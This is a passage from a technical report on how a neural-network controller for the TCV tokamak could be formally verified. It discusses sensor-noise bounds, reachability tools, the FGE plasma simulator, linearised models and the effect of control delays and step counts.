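Splitting can mostly ignore these variables. One of α,β-CROWN's rules for choosing a cut takes the linear lower bound a·x + b that it has just computed and cuts the input with the largest value of

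|aⱼ| × (width of input j's range).

Under this rule, the tool rarely splits an input with a narrow range or a small effect. It therefore leaves the noise ranges unsplit, which makes its bounds looser.

How loose depends on the limit that the verifier sets for the Gaussian noise. The expected number of noise values beyond a given limit in one second of control is easy to work out:

| Limit, in standard deviations | Expected number beyond it in one second |
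|---|---|
| 3 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 58 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

These averages hold even if the noise is correlated between sensors or over time, as long as each value is Gaussian. A proof that assumes the noise stays within four standard deviations would cover almost no full second of control, so six is a more realistic limit.

The problem with allowing six standard deviations is that the proof must then cover all 91 sensors being off by that much at once, in whichever directions do the most harm. For example, if a unit adds the 91 readings with equal weights, and each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 9.5σ. The proof must allow for an error of 546σ, which is about 57 standard deviations of the sum.

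A verifier could reduce the worst case by limiting the length of the whole noise vector (the square root of the sum of squares) instead of limiting each sensor separately. Over one second, the noise exceeds a length of about 13.3σ as rarely as it leaves the six-deviation box, but the length limit reduces the worst case for the sum from 546σ to about 127σ. Linear relaxation needs only a small change to use this limit, because the lowest value of a·v over a ball of radius ρ is −ρ times the length of a. Tools that accept only boxes would need that change first.

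The pessimism grows over time because bounded noise may take its worst value at every step. The claim therefore has to hold even if the sensors are wrong in the same harmful way for a full second. If an error shrinks by 10% per step and picks up one new noise value each time, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leaves it with a standard deviation of about 2.3σ, whereas noise held at 6σ drives it to 60σ. A controller could thus be safe in almost every real discharge even though the bounded-noise claim about it is false.

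The Gaussian model is also doubtful that far out. Degrave and colleagues fitted it to data from a phase of steady plasma operation, after TCV's filters had smoothed the signals. Under this model, a reading beyond six standard deviations would occur only once in several hundred discharges. A rare large error on the real machine is more likely to come from a faulty or badly calibrated sensor.

The 2022 sensor model has a delay and noise but no lasting offset in the readings. The DIII-D results are a good reason to worry about calibration, which a verifier could address by adding one unknown offset per sensor, held constant for the whole discharge. This would add at most 92 variables in total, instead of 91 at every step. However, the controller never trained against such offsets, so it may not tolerate large ones.

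### Targets make the loop change with time

The targets are inputs to the network, but they come from a fixed table, so all 134 values are known in advance for every step. Between the times listed in the table, each target changes linearly from one listed value to the next.

In the formula for the first layer, they appear only in the term W_r r + b₁, which is then a known constant. So a verifier can replace the 226-input network with a 92-input network whose first-layer bias changes from step to step. The closed loop becomes

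x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k, p, v_k),

with a different function F_k whenever the targets move. A bound for one step does not automatically carry over to the next, even if the plasma is in the same state. On a straight stretch of the table, though, a single extra variable running from 0 to 1 describes all the targets at once, so a tool could bound the network for the whole stretch in one calculation.

This simplicity depends on fixing the table of targets before the discharge. Degrave and colleagues mention that a later version could receive its targets during the discharge. The proof would then have to cover every target that might arrive. If the targets depended on measurements, the rule that chose them would also be part of the control loop.

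Wang and colleagues encountered this kind of interaction on TCV with a different controller of their own. In discharge 87970, a low reserve of ohmic flux triggered an early shutdown, and the controller began to lower the plasma current and elongation as intended. The machine-protection system misclassified the rapid change in current as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. A proof about the shape controller alone would have missed this, because the failure came from how the new targets interacted with the protection system.

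### Proofs for controllers with imperfect information

A few groups have verified controllers that do not see the full state. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, produced the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers of this kind. Their controllers come with an observer, a program that runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects it whenever the predicted readings differ from the actual ones:

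x̂_{t+1} = f(x̂_t, u_t) + φ(x̂_t, y_t − h(x̂_t)) − φ(x̂_t, 0).

Here x̂ is the estimated state, h is the sensor map and φ is a neural network. Subtracting the last term ensures that a correct estimate stays correct. The proof shows that an energy-like function of the state x and the estimation error e = x̂ − x falls at every step. Including the error doubles the number of dimensions the proof must cover.

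The smaller example is a pendulum whose controller receives only the angle. With two states and two errors, the proof took 94 seconds. The larger example is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and holds its height using six laser distance readings. That proof has eight dimensions, four for the state and four for the errors, and took 8.9 hours. Both proofs assume exact sensors and uncertain starting conditions, so they don't address sensor noise.

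Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, cut the time for the quadrotor proof to 0.8 hours and made the region it covers 164 times larger. They trained the controller to make the verifier's computed bounds tight, and split difficult regions during training. The verifier then started from these smaller regions. Without them, it had not finished after 12 hours.

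Even so, the verifier examined 2.7 billion pieces, about as many as cutting each of the eight ranges into 15 parts would make. For a quadrotor whose controller receives all six state variables, Shi and colleagues needed 154 million pieces and 49 seconds. The two tasks differ in more than their sensors, but the comparison gives some idea of how much work two more dimensions add. Cutting 23 ranges equally finely, for TCV's coil currents, plasma current and three plasma parameters, would make about 10²⁷ pieces. A good splitting rule would leave many of those ranges whole, but probably not enough to make the number of pieces manageable.

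The TCV controller is simpler in that it has no observer, so there are no estimation errors to track and the dimensions do not double. But both quadrotor results depend on training the controller together with its certificate, and the TCV controller's weights are fixed.

**Hamilton–Jacobi reachability** works with any fixed controller and allows for sensor errors. For each state it computes the smallest safety margin along the worst possible trajectory,

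V(x, t) = min l(x(τ)) over all later times τ, disturbances and sensor errors,

where l is zero or negative in the unsafe region. If V is positive, the state is safe. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the time horizon on a grid that covers the whole state space.

Standard Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis assumes that the controller sees the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) instead combines the sensors, estimator and controller into one function, much as a TCV proof would combine the sensor map with the policy network. The paper's experiments simplify this to x̂ = x + e, where the estimate x̂ is the true state x plus a bounded error e, and leave more general sensor maps for future work. A TCV proof would need those more general maps, because TCV's network never forms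 an estimate x̂.

In one experiment, a neural network estimates a taxiing aircraft's sideways offset and heading from camera images, and a simple formula steers it along the runway. Lin and colleagues set the error bounds to cover a chosen share of the errors seen on test images. The aircraft provably stayed on the runway for 20 seconds when that share was at most 99.68%. At 99.7% the same controller was no longer safe, although some controllers with different gains were. A TCV proof that left out 0.32% of control steps would miss 32 steps every second.

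In the other experiment, a neural network steers a rover around obstacles in the dark while the rover's position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction. α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes to bound the network's output across the grid, and the backwards calculation took another 20 seconds. For a second controller on the same task, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the backwards calculation had found.

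The grid gives tight results. On a simplified rover problem, the set-based tool NNV 2.0 marked a potentially unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid's. But a strict proof would have to bound the grid's numerical error. The bigger obstacle is the number of grid points. Three state variables and time already needed 100 million, and TCV's 19 coil currents alone would need 10¹⁹ with only ten points per variable.

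| System | Dimensions in the proof | What the controller receives | Sensor error | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Yang and colleagues) | 4 | 1 angle | None | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor (Yang and colleagues) | 8 | 6 distances | None | 8.9 hours |
| Planar quadrotor (Shi and colleagues) | 8 | 6 distances | None | 0.8 hours |
| Taxiing aircraft (Lin and colleagues) | 3, plus time | 2 estimates | Bounded | Up to 2 s |
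| Rover with neural controller (Lin and colleagues) | 3, plus time | 3 estimates | Bounded, growing | About 30 minutes |
| TCV | 19 coil currents, plus plasma and vessel currents and plasma parameters | 92 readings | Gaussian in training | No proof known |

A newer approach avoids both grids and splitting. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one at TCV, train neural observers and certify them with one matrix inequality that covers all possible estimation errors. They name plasma magnetic control among the fields that need reliable state estimates. The matrix grows with the number of neurons, so the computation does not multiply with every added state variable the way it does with splitting. Large networks still require so much computation that the team first trains them on sampled errors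 and imposes the inequality only at the end.

Their method certifies an estimator, which the TCV controller lacks, although they expect the framework to extend to neural controllers. It also assumes that sensor readings are linear in the state (y = Cx) and that the plant is linear apart from a disturbance whose rate of change has a known limit. TCV's sensor readings are nearly linear in the state near a single equilibrium. To use such a method there, an engineer would have to bound how far the plasma's current distribution departs from a linear response as the coil and vessel currents change.

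## The plasma simulator as the model a proof would need

FGE calculates how the plasma's current distribution responds to the coil and vessel currents. The policy was trained on FGE, so FGE is the natural plant model for a proof. The code originated in Carpanese's EPFL thesis, *Development of free-boundary equilibrium and transport solvers* (2021), and *FGE* (Heiß, Merle and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest version.

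### What FGE computes

The simplest of FGE's equations describe the metal. Let I_e be the currents in the coils and vessel, and I_y the plasma currents in the cells of a grid. Then

M_ee dI_e/dt + M_ey dI_y/dt + R_e I_e = V.

R_e contains the resistances. The matrices M_ee and M_ey contain inductances, which determine how much voltage a changing current induces in each conductor. V lists the coil voltages, with zeros for the vessel because it has no power supply.

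The plasma has no equation of motion. In a tokamak, magnetic disturbances cross the plasma between a million and a trillion times faster than resistance changes its currents, according to Lebon (2022), in *Validation of Kalman Filter method for vertical position and speed estimation*. FGE therefore assumes that magnetic force and pressure balance at every instant. For a plasma that is symmetric around the ring, this balance is the Grad–Shafranov equation:

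Δ*ψ = −4π² ( μ₀ R² p′(ψ) + T(ψ) T′(ψ) ).

Here ψ is the magnetic flux through a horizontal disc bounded by the ring through a given point. The left side is short for R ∂/∂R ( (1/R) ∂ψ/∂R ) + ∂²ψ/∂Z² and is proportional to R times the density of current flowing around the ring. On the right, μ₀ is a physical constant, p is the pressure, T is R times the toroidal field, and a prime means a derivative with respect to ψ. The p′ term is the current that goes with the pressure gradient, and the TT′ term comes from the plasma's own effect on the toroidal field. The equation is nonlinear because the flux determines where the current flows, and the current changes the flux.

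Force balance does not determine p′ and TT′, so FGE builds them from a few fixed curves. In Lebon's set-up for TCV, the plasma current, the normalised pressure and the central safety factor determine the curves' three coefficients.

The last equation gives the total plasma current I_p. In its simplest version, FGE treats the whole plasma as one loop of wire:

L_p dI_p/dt + M_pe dI_e/dt + R_p (I_p − I_ni) = 0.

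L_p and R_p are the plasma's inductance and resistance, M_pe describes its coupling to the metal, and I_ni is any current that heating beams or waves drive directly. Degrave and colleagues describe a "lumped" equation of this kind.

### How many states it has

| Part of the model | Size for TCV | How it enters a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Coil circuits | 19 | States |
| Vessel | 256 filaments, or 80 combined modes | States |
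| Total plasma current | 1 | State |
| Profile coefficients | 3 | Follow from the plasma current and two parameters |
| Grid | 28 × 65 = 1,820 points | FGE solves for them at every step |

The filament count comes from Lebon, and the grid and the 80 modes come from Heiß and colleagues. Together, these values give a plant with 276 states, or 100 with the smaller vessel model. The simulator used in training may have had a different number of vessel modes.

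FGE has to find about 2,000 unknowns at every time step, because it solves for the new conductor currents, the profile coefficients and the plasma current in each grid cell together. It collects all the equations into one condition,

F(x_new, x_old, V) = 0,

and solves it by Newton's method, which replaces F with a linear approximation around the latest guess, solves that for a correction and repeats. In tests on a TCV discharge, Heiß and colleagues needed an average of 2.1 rounds per step at a tight tolerance, and under 10 ms of computing time on a desktop processor. A second of training simulation took 50,000 such solves.

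Newton's method can fail. Lebon warns that the solution may not be unique and that the method might not converge.

### A boundary that switches between the wall and an X-point

FGE also has to find the edge of the plasma, since current flows only inside it. The edge is the last closed contour of ψ. In a limited plasma this contour touches the wall, and in a diverted plasma it passes through an X-point. If ψ is highest at the plasma's centre, the edge has the flux

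ψ_edge = max(ψ_wall, ψ_X),

where ψ_wall is the highest flux on the wall and ψ_X is the flux at the X-point.

A maximum is continuous in its two arguments, with a kink where they are equal, and verification tools already handle such kinks in ReLU networks. The arguments themselves are harder to handle. FGE finds ψ_X by searching the grid for saddle points and fitting a quadratic around each one, and a saddle point can appear or vanish as the currents change. The point of contact can also jump from one part of the wall to another.

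Control theorists call a plant that switches between sets of equations a hybrid system. In the main TCV demonstration, the plasma goes from limited to diverted and back, so a proof would have to cover both switches. Around each switch, the reachable set would contain both limited and diverted states. A verification tool would have to follow the two groups separately or use one enclosure wide enough for both.

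### What the tools expect instead

Sasaki and colleagues define the competition's plants by an explicit equation, ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the rate of change of every state directly. For the cart with a rotating weight, the whole plant is

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), ẋ₃ = x₄, ẋ₄ = u.

FGE has no such formula, because the rates of change depend on a plasma current distribution that a computer must first solve for.

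Other tools accept a computation graph, and a fixed number of Newton rounds could in principle form one. But each round searches for X-points and solves a linear system that has up to 2,000 unknowns and coefficients that depend on the plasma. Bounding each of these operations separately over a set of states would probably give bounds too wide to be useful. A more realistic proof would replace FGE with a simpler model and bound the difference between the two.

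### A linear model around one equilibrium

FGE can generate a linear model itself. Heiß and colleagues divide the unknowns into static ones, x_S, such as the plasma current in each cell, and dynamic ones, x_D, such as the conductor currents. If F_S is the force-balance part of F, small changes at fixed plasma parameters satisfy

δx_S = −(∂F_S/∂x_S)⁻¹ (∂F_S/∂x_D) δx_D.

The plasma's response is now a fixed matrix, so the grid drops out. What remains is

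d(δx_D)/dt = A δx_D + B δu, with measurements y = y₀ + C δx_D.

The number of states depends on how finely the model divides the coils and vessel, regardless of the grid's resolution. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026) derives the same form for an American spherical tokamak. It calls the result an approximation to the "true" equations and notes that C, like the rest of the model, depends on the chosen equilibrium.

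The approximation is very good close to that equilibrium. Heiß and colleagues ran both models for 100 ms on Anamak, a fictitious tokamak, and disturbed a diverted plasma with vertical kicks. The results matched almost exactly until a kick pushed the plasma onto the wall. They then differed because the linear model still described a diverted plasma, but they converged again as the plasma returned. Linear models are evidently good enough for designing controllers, since a predictive controller recently demonstrated on TCV relies on a model linearised near the target, according to Wang and colleagues.

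A proof needs more than a good match on test runs. It would use

d(δx_D)/dt = A δx_D + B δu + e, with |e| ≤ ε,

where ε bounds everything the linear model leaves out, for every state and parameter value in a stated region. Sampling FGE would give an estimate of ε but not a guaranteed bound. A discharge that raises the current, stretches the plasma and moves it 10 cm would also need a chain of linear models, each with its own region and ε.

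### Large linear plants, and what a network does to them

A linear plant with 276 states is small for linear verification. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2018) handles far larger plants, provided they are linear apart from a constant term. In a linear system, the response to a combination of disturbances is the sum of the separate responses (superposition), so a tool can simulate a few directions of the starting set and add up the results. The method is efficient when the starting set and the quantities to check involve few directions, even if the plant has many states. For nonlinear plants, the same paper puts the limit of Taylor models at around ten variables, which DiffReach has since exceeded.

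The billion-variable method uses convergent numerical schemes, whose error shrinks to zero as the computation is refined. A strict proof also requires a bound on the remaining error. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) uses such a bound in a related method, which approximates e^C v, for a large matrix C and a vector v, by a combination of v, Cv, C²v and so on. The method also allows inputs that are known only within limits. A TCV model would not need to approximate e^C v this way, since a laptop can compute the exponential of a 276 × 276 matrix directly.

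Adding the policy network breaks superposition, because the network's response to two disturbances together is not the sum of its responses to each. A tool can no longer calculate the state at the end of the discharge directly from the state at the start, and has to bound the 19 commands again at every control step. Calculating the plant's response at each step still takes little compute and is exact for zonotopes.

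*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) tests this combination on a platoon of vehicles. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units steers the first vehicle, and each of the others follows by a simple tracking rule. The longest platoon had 50 vehicles with four states each, or 200 states in total. The interval method's computing time grew more slowly with platoon length than JuliaReach's. This is encouraging for a 100-state or 276-state plasma model, but the network read only four states and set two commands, over 1.5 seconds. On TCV, the network drives every coil, and the plasma couples all the coils.

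With a network in the loop, the growth of the over-approximation is likely to matter more than the number of currents. Let w be the width of the computed set in its worst direction. Suppose feedback shrinks w by 10% per step, while linear relaxation adds an error c w², since the gap between a smooth curve and its bounding lines grows roughly with the square of the range. Then

w_next = 0.9 w + c w².

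The set shrinks if w starts below 0.1/c and grows until the bounds are useless if w starts above it. Sensor noise and the linear model's error ε add d to the width at every step, so the width can settle only if d is at most 0.0025/c. A tool might therefore handle 10,000 steps as easily as 100 or fail within the first few dozen, depending on the network's curvature and the size of the disturbances.

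### A smaller plant with a bounded error

A verifier could reduce the number of states in the same way as the 80-mode vessel model. When nothing drives them, the 256 filament currents decay as a combination of fixed patterns, each at its own rate. Heiß and colleagues leave out the fastest-decaying patterns to save computing time.

For a proof, the omitted currents need a limit. If a pattern has amplitude a, decay rate λ and a driving term d(t) from changing coil and plasma currents, then

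da/dt = −λa + d(t).

If |d(t)| never exceeds D, the amplitude never exceeds its starting value plus D/λ. Patterns that decay fast have a large λ, so they contribute little, and the verifier can add their contribution to the disturbance.

But D depends on how fast the plasma moves, which the proof must bound. The verifier could assume a value for D, then justify it by proving that the reduced loop stays below that value with the extra disturbance included. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* reports that reduction methods have already helped verify linear systems with around a thousand variables. The vertical instability makes reduction harder on TCV, because the vessel currents slow the instability and a reduced model that slightly changes its growth rate could change the verification result.

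A rigid plasma model, which lets the plasma move but not change shape, is simpler still. Carpanese's thesis compared growth rates from FGE with those from a rigid model for several TCV plasmas and found good agreement. A rigid model could therefore support a claim about vertical position, but a claim about the 2 cm tolerance on the boundary requires a model in which the plasma can change shape.

Lebon's project treated these errors the way engineers usually do. It used a Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements, with a linearised FGE to track the plasma's position in several TCV discharges. Lebon represented the mismatch between the linear model and the full one as extra random noise and tuned its size until the filter worked well. This is sensible for an estimator, but a tuned variance doesn't set a maximum for the error.

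### Enclosing the implicit solve

Mathematicians have a method for turning an approximate solution of F(x) = 0 into a proved one. *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* (2026) walks through it for an equilibrium with three variables. A computer first finds an approximate root x̄ by ordinary arithmetic. It also takes a matrix A that roughly inverts the derivative of F, and considers the map x − A F(x), which leaves any root of F where it is. Interval arithmetic, which rounds every result outwards, then provides two bounds:

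- Y bounds how far the map moves x̄.
- Z bounds how much the map stretches distances within a chosen radius of x̄.

If Z is below 1 and r = Y/(1 − Z) is within that radius, a true root exists within r of x̄, and it is the only root in that neighbourhood. For x² − 2 = 0 with x̄ = 1.414, A = 0.3536 and a radius of 0.01, Y is 0.000214, Z is 0.0071 and r is 0.000215, which is slightly more than the actual distance from x̄ to √2.

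The same idea works for equations that resemble Grad–Shafranov. *Validated numerical solutions for some semilinear elliptic equations on the disk* (2017) proves results for six models in which, as in a plasma, second derivatives of the unknown equal a nonlinear function of it. A computer checked that the corresponding stretching bound was at most 3/4. Unlike the edge of a disk, which is fixed, the edge of a plasma is part of the solution.

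FGE's grid equations would be a much bigger case, but perhaps not impossible. The code already calculates exact derivatives of all its equations, which an interval version could reuse. Multiplying two 2,000 × 2,000 matrices takes about 16 billion operations. Doing this once for each of the 50,000 solves in a second of plasma would take a desktop computer minutes to hours, and interval arithmetic would increase that time by a modest factor.

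A set of states is harder to handle than a single state because the enclosure would have to hold for every combination of coil and vessel currents in the reachable set, and no single x̄ is close to the solution for all of them. A verifier could let x̄ vary linearly with the currents, so that Y has to cover only the solution's nonlinear dependence on them. This calculation would also supply the missing bound on the linear model's error. It would fail near states where the plasma boundary switches between being set by the wall and by an X-point, because the derivative jumps there, or if the set became so wide that Z reached 1.

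Multiple solutions are a real concern, as *Multiple solutions to the static forward free-boundary Grad-Shafranov problem on MAST-U* (2025) shows. The paper starts from one moment of a real discharge with a plasma current of about 750 kA, varies parameters such as that current, and follows several branches of solutions. *Qualitative bifurcation diagram for Grad-Shafranov type equations* (2026) extends estimates of the thresholds that guarantee a unique solution, but this helps only partly because the estimates are for general equations of this type, not for a particular machine.

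A proof about TCV wouldn't need global uniqueness if it showed that the plasma stays on one branch of equilibria. The MAST-U paper cites a theorem that a branch should end only where the derivative of the equations becomes singular. If the solver fails anywhere else, the cause is probably numerical. A successful enclosure rules out a singular derivative throughout the set, so it would prove that the equilibrium exists and connects to the previous one, and the safety claim should rest on that kind of result rather than on the solver having converged.

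### Learned models of the plasma

A neural network trained to imitate FGE would be the easiest plant for existing tools to analyze, because the whole loop would become one computation graph. The verifier would then have to prove a bound on the difference between the network and FGE that holds for every state in the region.

Imitating the simulator well is already difficult. Wang and colleagues left the vessel currents out of the inputs to their shape-to-current network because including them greatly enlarged the space the network had to learn, which was impractical with their resources. A plant model for a proof must include these currents because they govern the vertical instability.

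A learned model of another part of TCV's behaviour, the rampdown, has done well in experiments. The rampdown is the phase in which operators reduce the plasma current to end a discharge. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) combined physics equations with neural networks and trained the model on 311 rampdowns. On 131 other discharges, its predictions of the main quantities were within tens of percent, even at the 95th percentile of error, which was accurate enough to plan better rampdowns. But the model takes the plasma's shape and rate of current change as inputs, not coil voltages, so it assumes that the magnetic controller works.

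One of those experiments also shows why a small average error is not enough. In discharge 81751, a slight deviation in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall raised the growth rate of the vertical instability tenfold, and the plasma was lost. A learned plant model could therefore predict the plasma boundary almost correctly and still get the growth rate badly wrong.

If the network predicted the flux, a verifier could bound how badly that prediction violates the Grad–Shafranov equation over a whole region, instead of comparing the network with FGE point by point. The prediction would replace x̄ in the enclosure method, and the violation would determine Y. Rizqan and colleagues verified a network of roughly this kind, but they checked where its flux peaks, not how well it satisfies the equation.

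### Where the simulator and TCV differ

A proof can tolerate errors in FGE but has to account for them. Degrave and colleagues' simulator describes the plasma's interior with three numbers instead of modelling the transport of heat and current. These numbers cannot reproduce every shape that a real current profile can take. FGE can now also calculate how the current profile spreads. Heiß and colleagues found good agreement with RAPTOR, an established transport code, but RAPTOR supplied the pressure and conductivity for that comparison. A verifier who used this option would have more states to track and would still need limits on the pressure.

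According to Felici, the model also entirely omits magnetic iron parts and currents that flow outside the plasma boundary. It assumes perfect symmetry around the ring and constant resistance in the conductors.

Heiß and colleagues compared FGE's vertical growth rates with those of KINX, a code based on more fundamental plasma physics. The two mostly agreed, but KINX gave lower values for a negative-triangularity plasma and for a simulated double plasma. The codes treat the vessel and plasma differently, so this doesn't show that FGE is wrong. FGE's higher values are the safer ones to assume in a proof, but four comparisons are too few to rely on.

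When its parameters are right, FGE follows a real discharge closely. Heiß and colleagues simulated 1.7 seconds of TCV discharge 61400 and obtained nearly the same plasma shapes and positions as in the experiment. But they took the pressure and internal inductance from a reconstruction of that discharge, and a feedback controller kept correcting the simulated plasma. The test therefore gives less evidence of how errors would build up in a prediction made before the discharge.

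Stuck power supplies require a different kind of model. TCV's supplies use thyristors, which are electronic switches, and the simulator approximates them with a delay and voltage offsets. Degrave and colleagues call this approximation conservative, but it leaves out sticking, which can hold a coil current at zero for an extended period. The team handled sticking through the reward instead.

A verifier could instead give each coil a normal mode, in which the circuit equation applies, and a stuck mode, in which the current stays at zero until the requested voltage exceeds a threshold or a maximum time has passed. Both limits would have to come from measurements on TCV. With 19 coils, the number of mode combinations is large. The verifier could drop the stuck mode if it could prove from the trained weights that the policy always requests more than the threshold voltage when a coil's current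 crosses zero.

### Getting hold of FGE

In 2022 an outsider needed a licence from EPFL to use the simulator, FGE. It is part of the Swiss Plasma Center's *MEQ suite*, whose source code is now public on EPFL's GitLab server under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may use, change and redistribute it, including for commercial purposes. As a wider policy, the Center is moving its codes towards full open-source licences after some thirty years of sharing them under its own agreement.

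The suite includes the linearised and rigid versions of FGE, so a verifier could begin with either. It also has a newer solver. The Swiss Data Science Center's *FastPlasmaSim* reports that this solver is more than twice as fast as the earlier one and that its computing time grows in proportion to the grid size rather than to its square.

The simulator's code is mostly MATLAB, with some parts in C. CORA is also a MATLAB tool, but it needs explicit plant equations, so the most practical option is to export the linear model's matrices to CORA. The public code has changed since 2022. To reproduce the plant the policy trained on, a verifier would have to match the old equations and settings, including the vessel model and the version of the plasma-current equation.

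## Ten thousand control steps a second

A closed-loop model of the plasma and the policy network has to specify when each one acts. On TCV they exchange signals every 100 microseconds. The details of that exchange determine what the plant state has to include and how many times a proof has to pass through the network.

### One cycle of the loop

Each cycle begins with raw sensor signals, which TCV's electronics pass through a low-pass filter to remove fast fluctuations. Software then routes and calibrates the signals. According to Degrave and colleagues, signal processing and logging take half of the cycle, which leaves 50 microseconds for the policy network. The computer then sends the voltage commands to the power supplies, which respond after a delay. Each command stays in force until the next one replaces it.

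In training, FGE took five 20-microsecond steps for every network evaluation, with the commanded voltages held constant. FGE solves its equations approximately at each step. In their later work, Tracey and colleagues loosened the solver's error tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which made training two to three times faster without significantly changing the simulated control. A proof about the equations can ignore this tolerance, but one about the numbers FGE produces would have to allow for a solver error 50,000 times per simulated second.

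Degrave and colleagues write that each step of the training loop uses "the observation from the previous step". This probably means the readings available when the step begins, but it could mean readings that are a full step older. Anyone verifying the controller would have to find out which, because the second meaning would make every measurement 0.1 ms older.

Even if the sensors, computer and power supplies all responded instantly, holding each command for a full cycle would leave it 100 microseconds out of date by the end, and 50 microseconds out of date on average. Langelaan (2020) reports in *Modelling of the FPS for the internal coils* that an analog circuit still controlled TCV's fastest coils, the ones inside the vessel, in 2020. An analog circuit has no steps, so it avoids this delay. Langelaan investigated what would change under a digital controller. The learned policy commands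 the internal coils at 10 kHz, like all the others.

### What delays add to the state

The power-supply model that Degrave and colleagues used has a bias as well as the offset that changes from one episode to the next. The bias is a known constant, so it adds nothing to the state. The offset adds at most 19 unknown constants, one for each coil.

Delays add more. Suppose that each voltage takes effect two steps after the network commands it. The currents in the machine then no longer determine what happens next, because two sets of commands are already on their way. The state has to include them. For a delay of d steps, it becomes

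s_k = (x_k, u_{k−1}, u_{k−2}, …, u_{k−d}),

where x_k contains the currents and each u contains 19 voltages. The delay therefore adds 19d numbers. If it is not a whole number of steps, the verifier rounds d up and lets the voltage change partway through the cycle.

If all the sensors have the same delay, the verifier can move that delay to the policy network's output and carry 19 voltages per step of delay instead of 92 old readings. This works because the network has no memory. Applying it to readings that are two steps old gives the same voltages as applying it to fresh readings and then waiting two steps, provided that the verifier shifts the table of targets to match. A total delay of three steps would then add 57 numbers, increasing the 100-state plasma model to 157 states and the 276-state model to 333.

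A continuous system with a delay generally has an infinite-dimensional state, because its future depends on the whole recent history of its inputs. Sample-and-hold control avoids this by changing the inputs only at fixed times, so a short list of past commands contains the same information.

A different power-supply model would need only one state for each supply and no list of commands. *An optimal real-time controller for vertical plasma stabilization* (2014) models TCV's fast power supply this way, using a transfer function with a gain and an integration time, and its predicted coil current follows the measured current. Modelling the sensor filters directly would add at least one state for each filtered signal, so the pure delay used in training is more convenient for a proof.

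The analysis has to include delays. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* calls it critical to include both measurement and actuation delays in simulations of vertical control, and recommends including at least the power-supply delay in any stability test.

Conventional vertical controllers can partly compensate for delay by responding to the plasma's velocity as well as its position. The NSTX-U tutorial describes this as the most widely used method, and the 2014 TCV controller takes velocity and position error as its two inputs. The policy network receives the readings from a single moment, so it can't compute velocity by comparing successive readings. It may detect motion indirectly, because a moving plasma induces currents in the vessel and those currents change the magnetic readings. If the policy relies on that effect, a proof of vertical stability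 will depend heavily on how accurately the plant model describes the vessel.

The later TCV controllers also carry some information forward deliberately. Tracey and colleagues gave the network the average plasma-current error since the handover, which the program can update at step t by

ē_t = ē_{t−1} + (e_t − ē_{t−1}) / t,

where e_t is the latest error. This update is linear, so a zonotope passes through it exactly. The factor 1/t does mean that the closed loop changes at every step, even when the targets are constant.

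### Why the number of steps matters more than the rate

The 50-microsecond limit applies only to the network running on TCV. The verifier works offline, so it can spend seconds or minutes on each control step. CORA took 227 seconds to complete a 500-step proof for CartPole, the pole-balancing benchmark. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 76 minutes.

A TCV step would take far longer to verify than a CartPole step, since the plant and the network are much larger. But fusion researchers already accept long calculations. Tracey and colleagues report that FGE took about 2 seconds to simulate a typical control step during training, so one simulated second of plasma took about five hours on a single processor core. A verifier that took a minute per step would need about a week to complete a proof covering one second of plasma.

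The harder problem is that one second of control contains 10,000 network evaluations, compared with 500 in a full CartPole run. If over-approximation makes the computed set grow by 0.1% per step, the set is 65% wider than at the start after 500 steps, which many proofs could tolerate. After 10,000 steps it is 22,000 times wider. A proof of this length therefore needs either computed sets that stop growing or a certificate, which removes the need to follow the steps.

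Linking all the steps in one graph, as CLIPPER can do for short horizons, would not solve this by itself. The graph for one second would contain 10,000 copies of the network, with about 10 million curved units in total. A tool could link the steps in shorter windows, but would still have to summarise the state between windows.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps may make the tools more conservative on CartPole, but frequency is probably not the whole explanation. If a controller acts twice as often, each command moves the plant about half as far. An error in the bound on that command then has about half the effect, so the total effect per second stays roughly the same. Total error does grow with frequency when a tool adds error at every step regardless of the step's length, for example by merging generators or replacing a complicated set with a simpler one.

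Comparing systems by growth time is fairer. This is the time an uncontrolled disturbance takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Linearising the competition's CartPole equations around the upright position gives a growth rate of 5.4 per second. The table compares this with the two TCV growth rates, assuming each plasma's rate stays constant for a full second.

| System | Uncontrolled growth per control step | Control steps | Growth times covered |
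|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 10 s | 11% | 500 | 54 |
| TCV main demonstration, 1 s | 1.5% | 10,000 | 150 |
| TCV at elongation 1.9, 1 s | 15% | 10,000 | 1,400 |

CartPole is nearly as unstable per step as the hardest TCV plasma, yet CORA proved CartPole's property for a reduced starting set. Measured by instability, the main demonstration is about three times as long as CartPole instead of twenty times. This is encouraging as far as instability is concerned, but CartPole has only four states and one command.

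### One unstable mode, step by step

Degrave and colleagues write the growth rate at elongation 1.9 as "more than 1.4 kHz", which here means 1,400 per second and not 1,400 oscillations per second. In one control step, an uncontrolled displacement grows by a factor of

e^(1400 × 0.0001) = e^0.14 ≈ 1.15.

Now let z_k be the plasma's vertical displacement at step k, and suppose that the controller's response subtracts a quarter of it:

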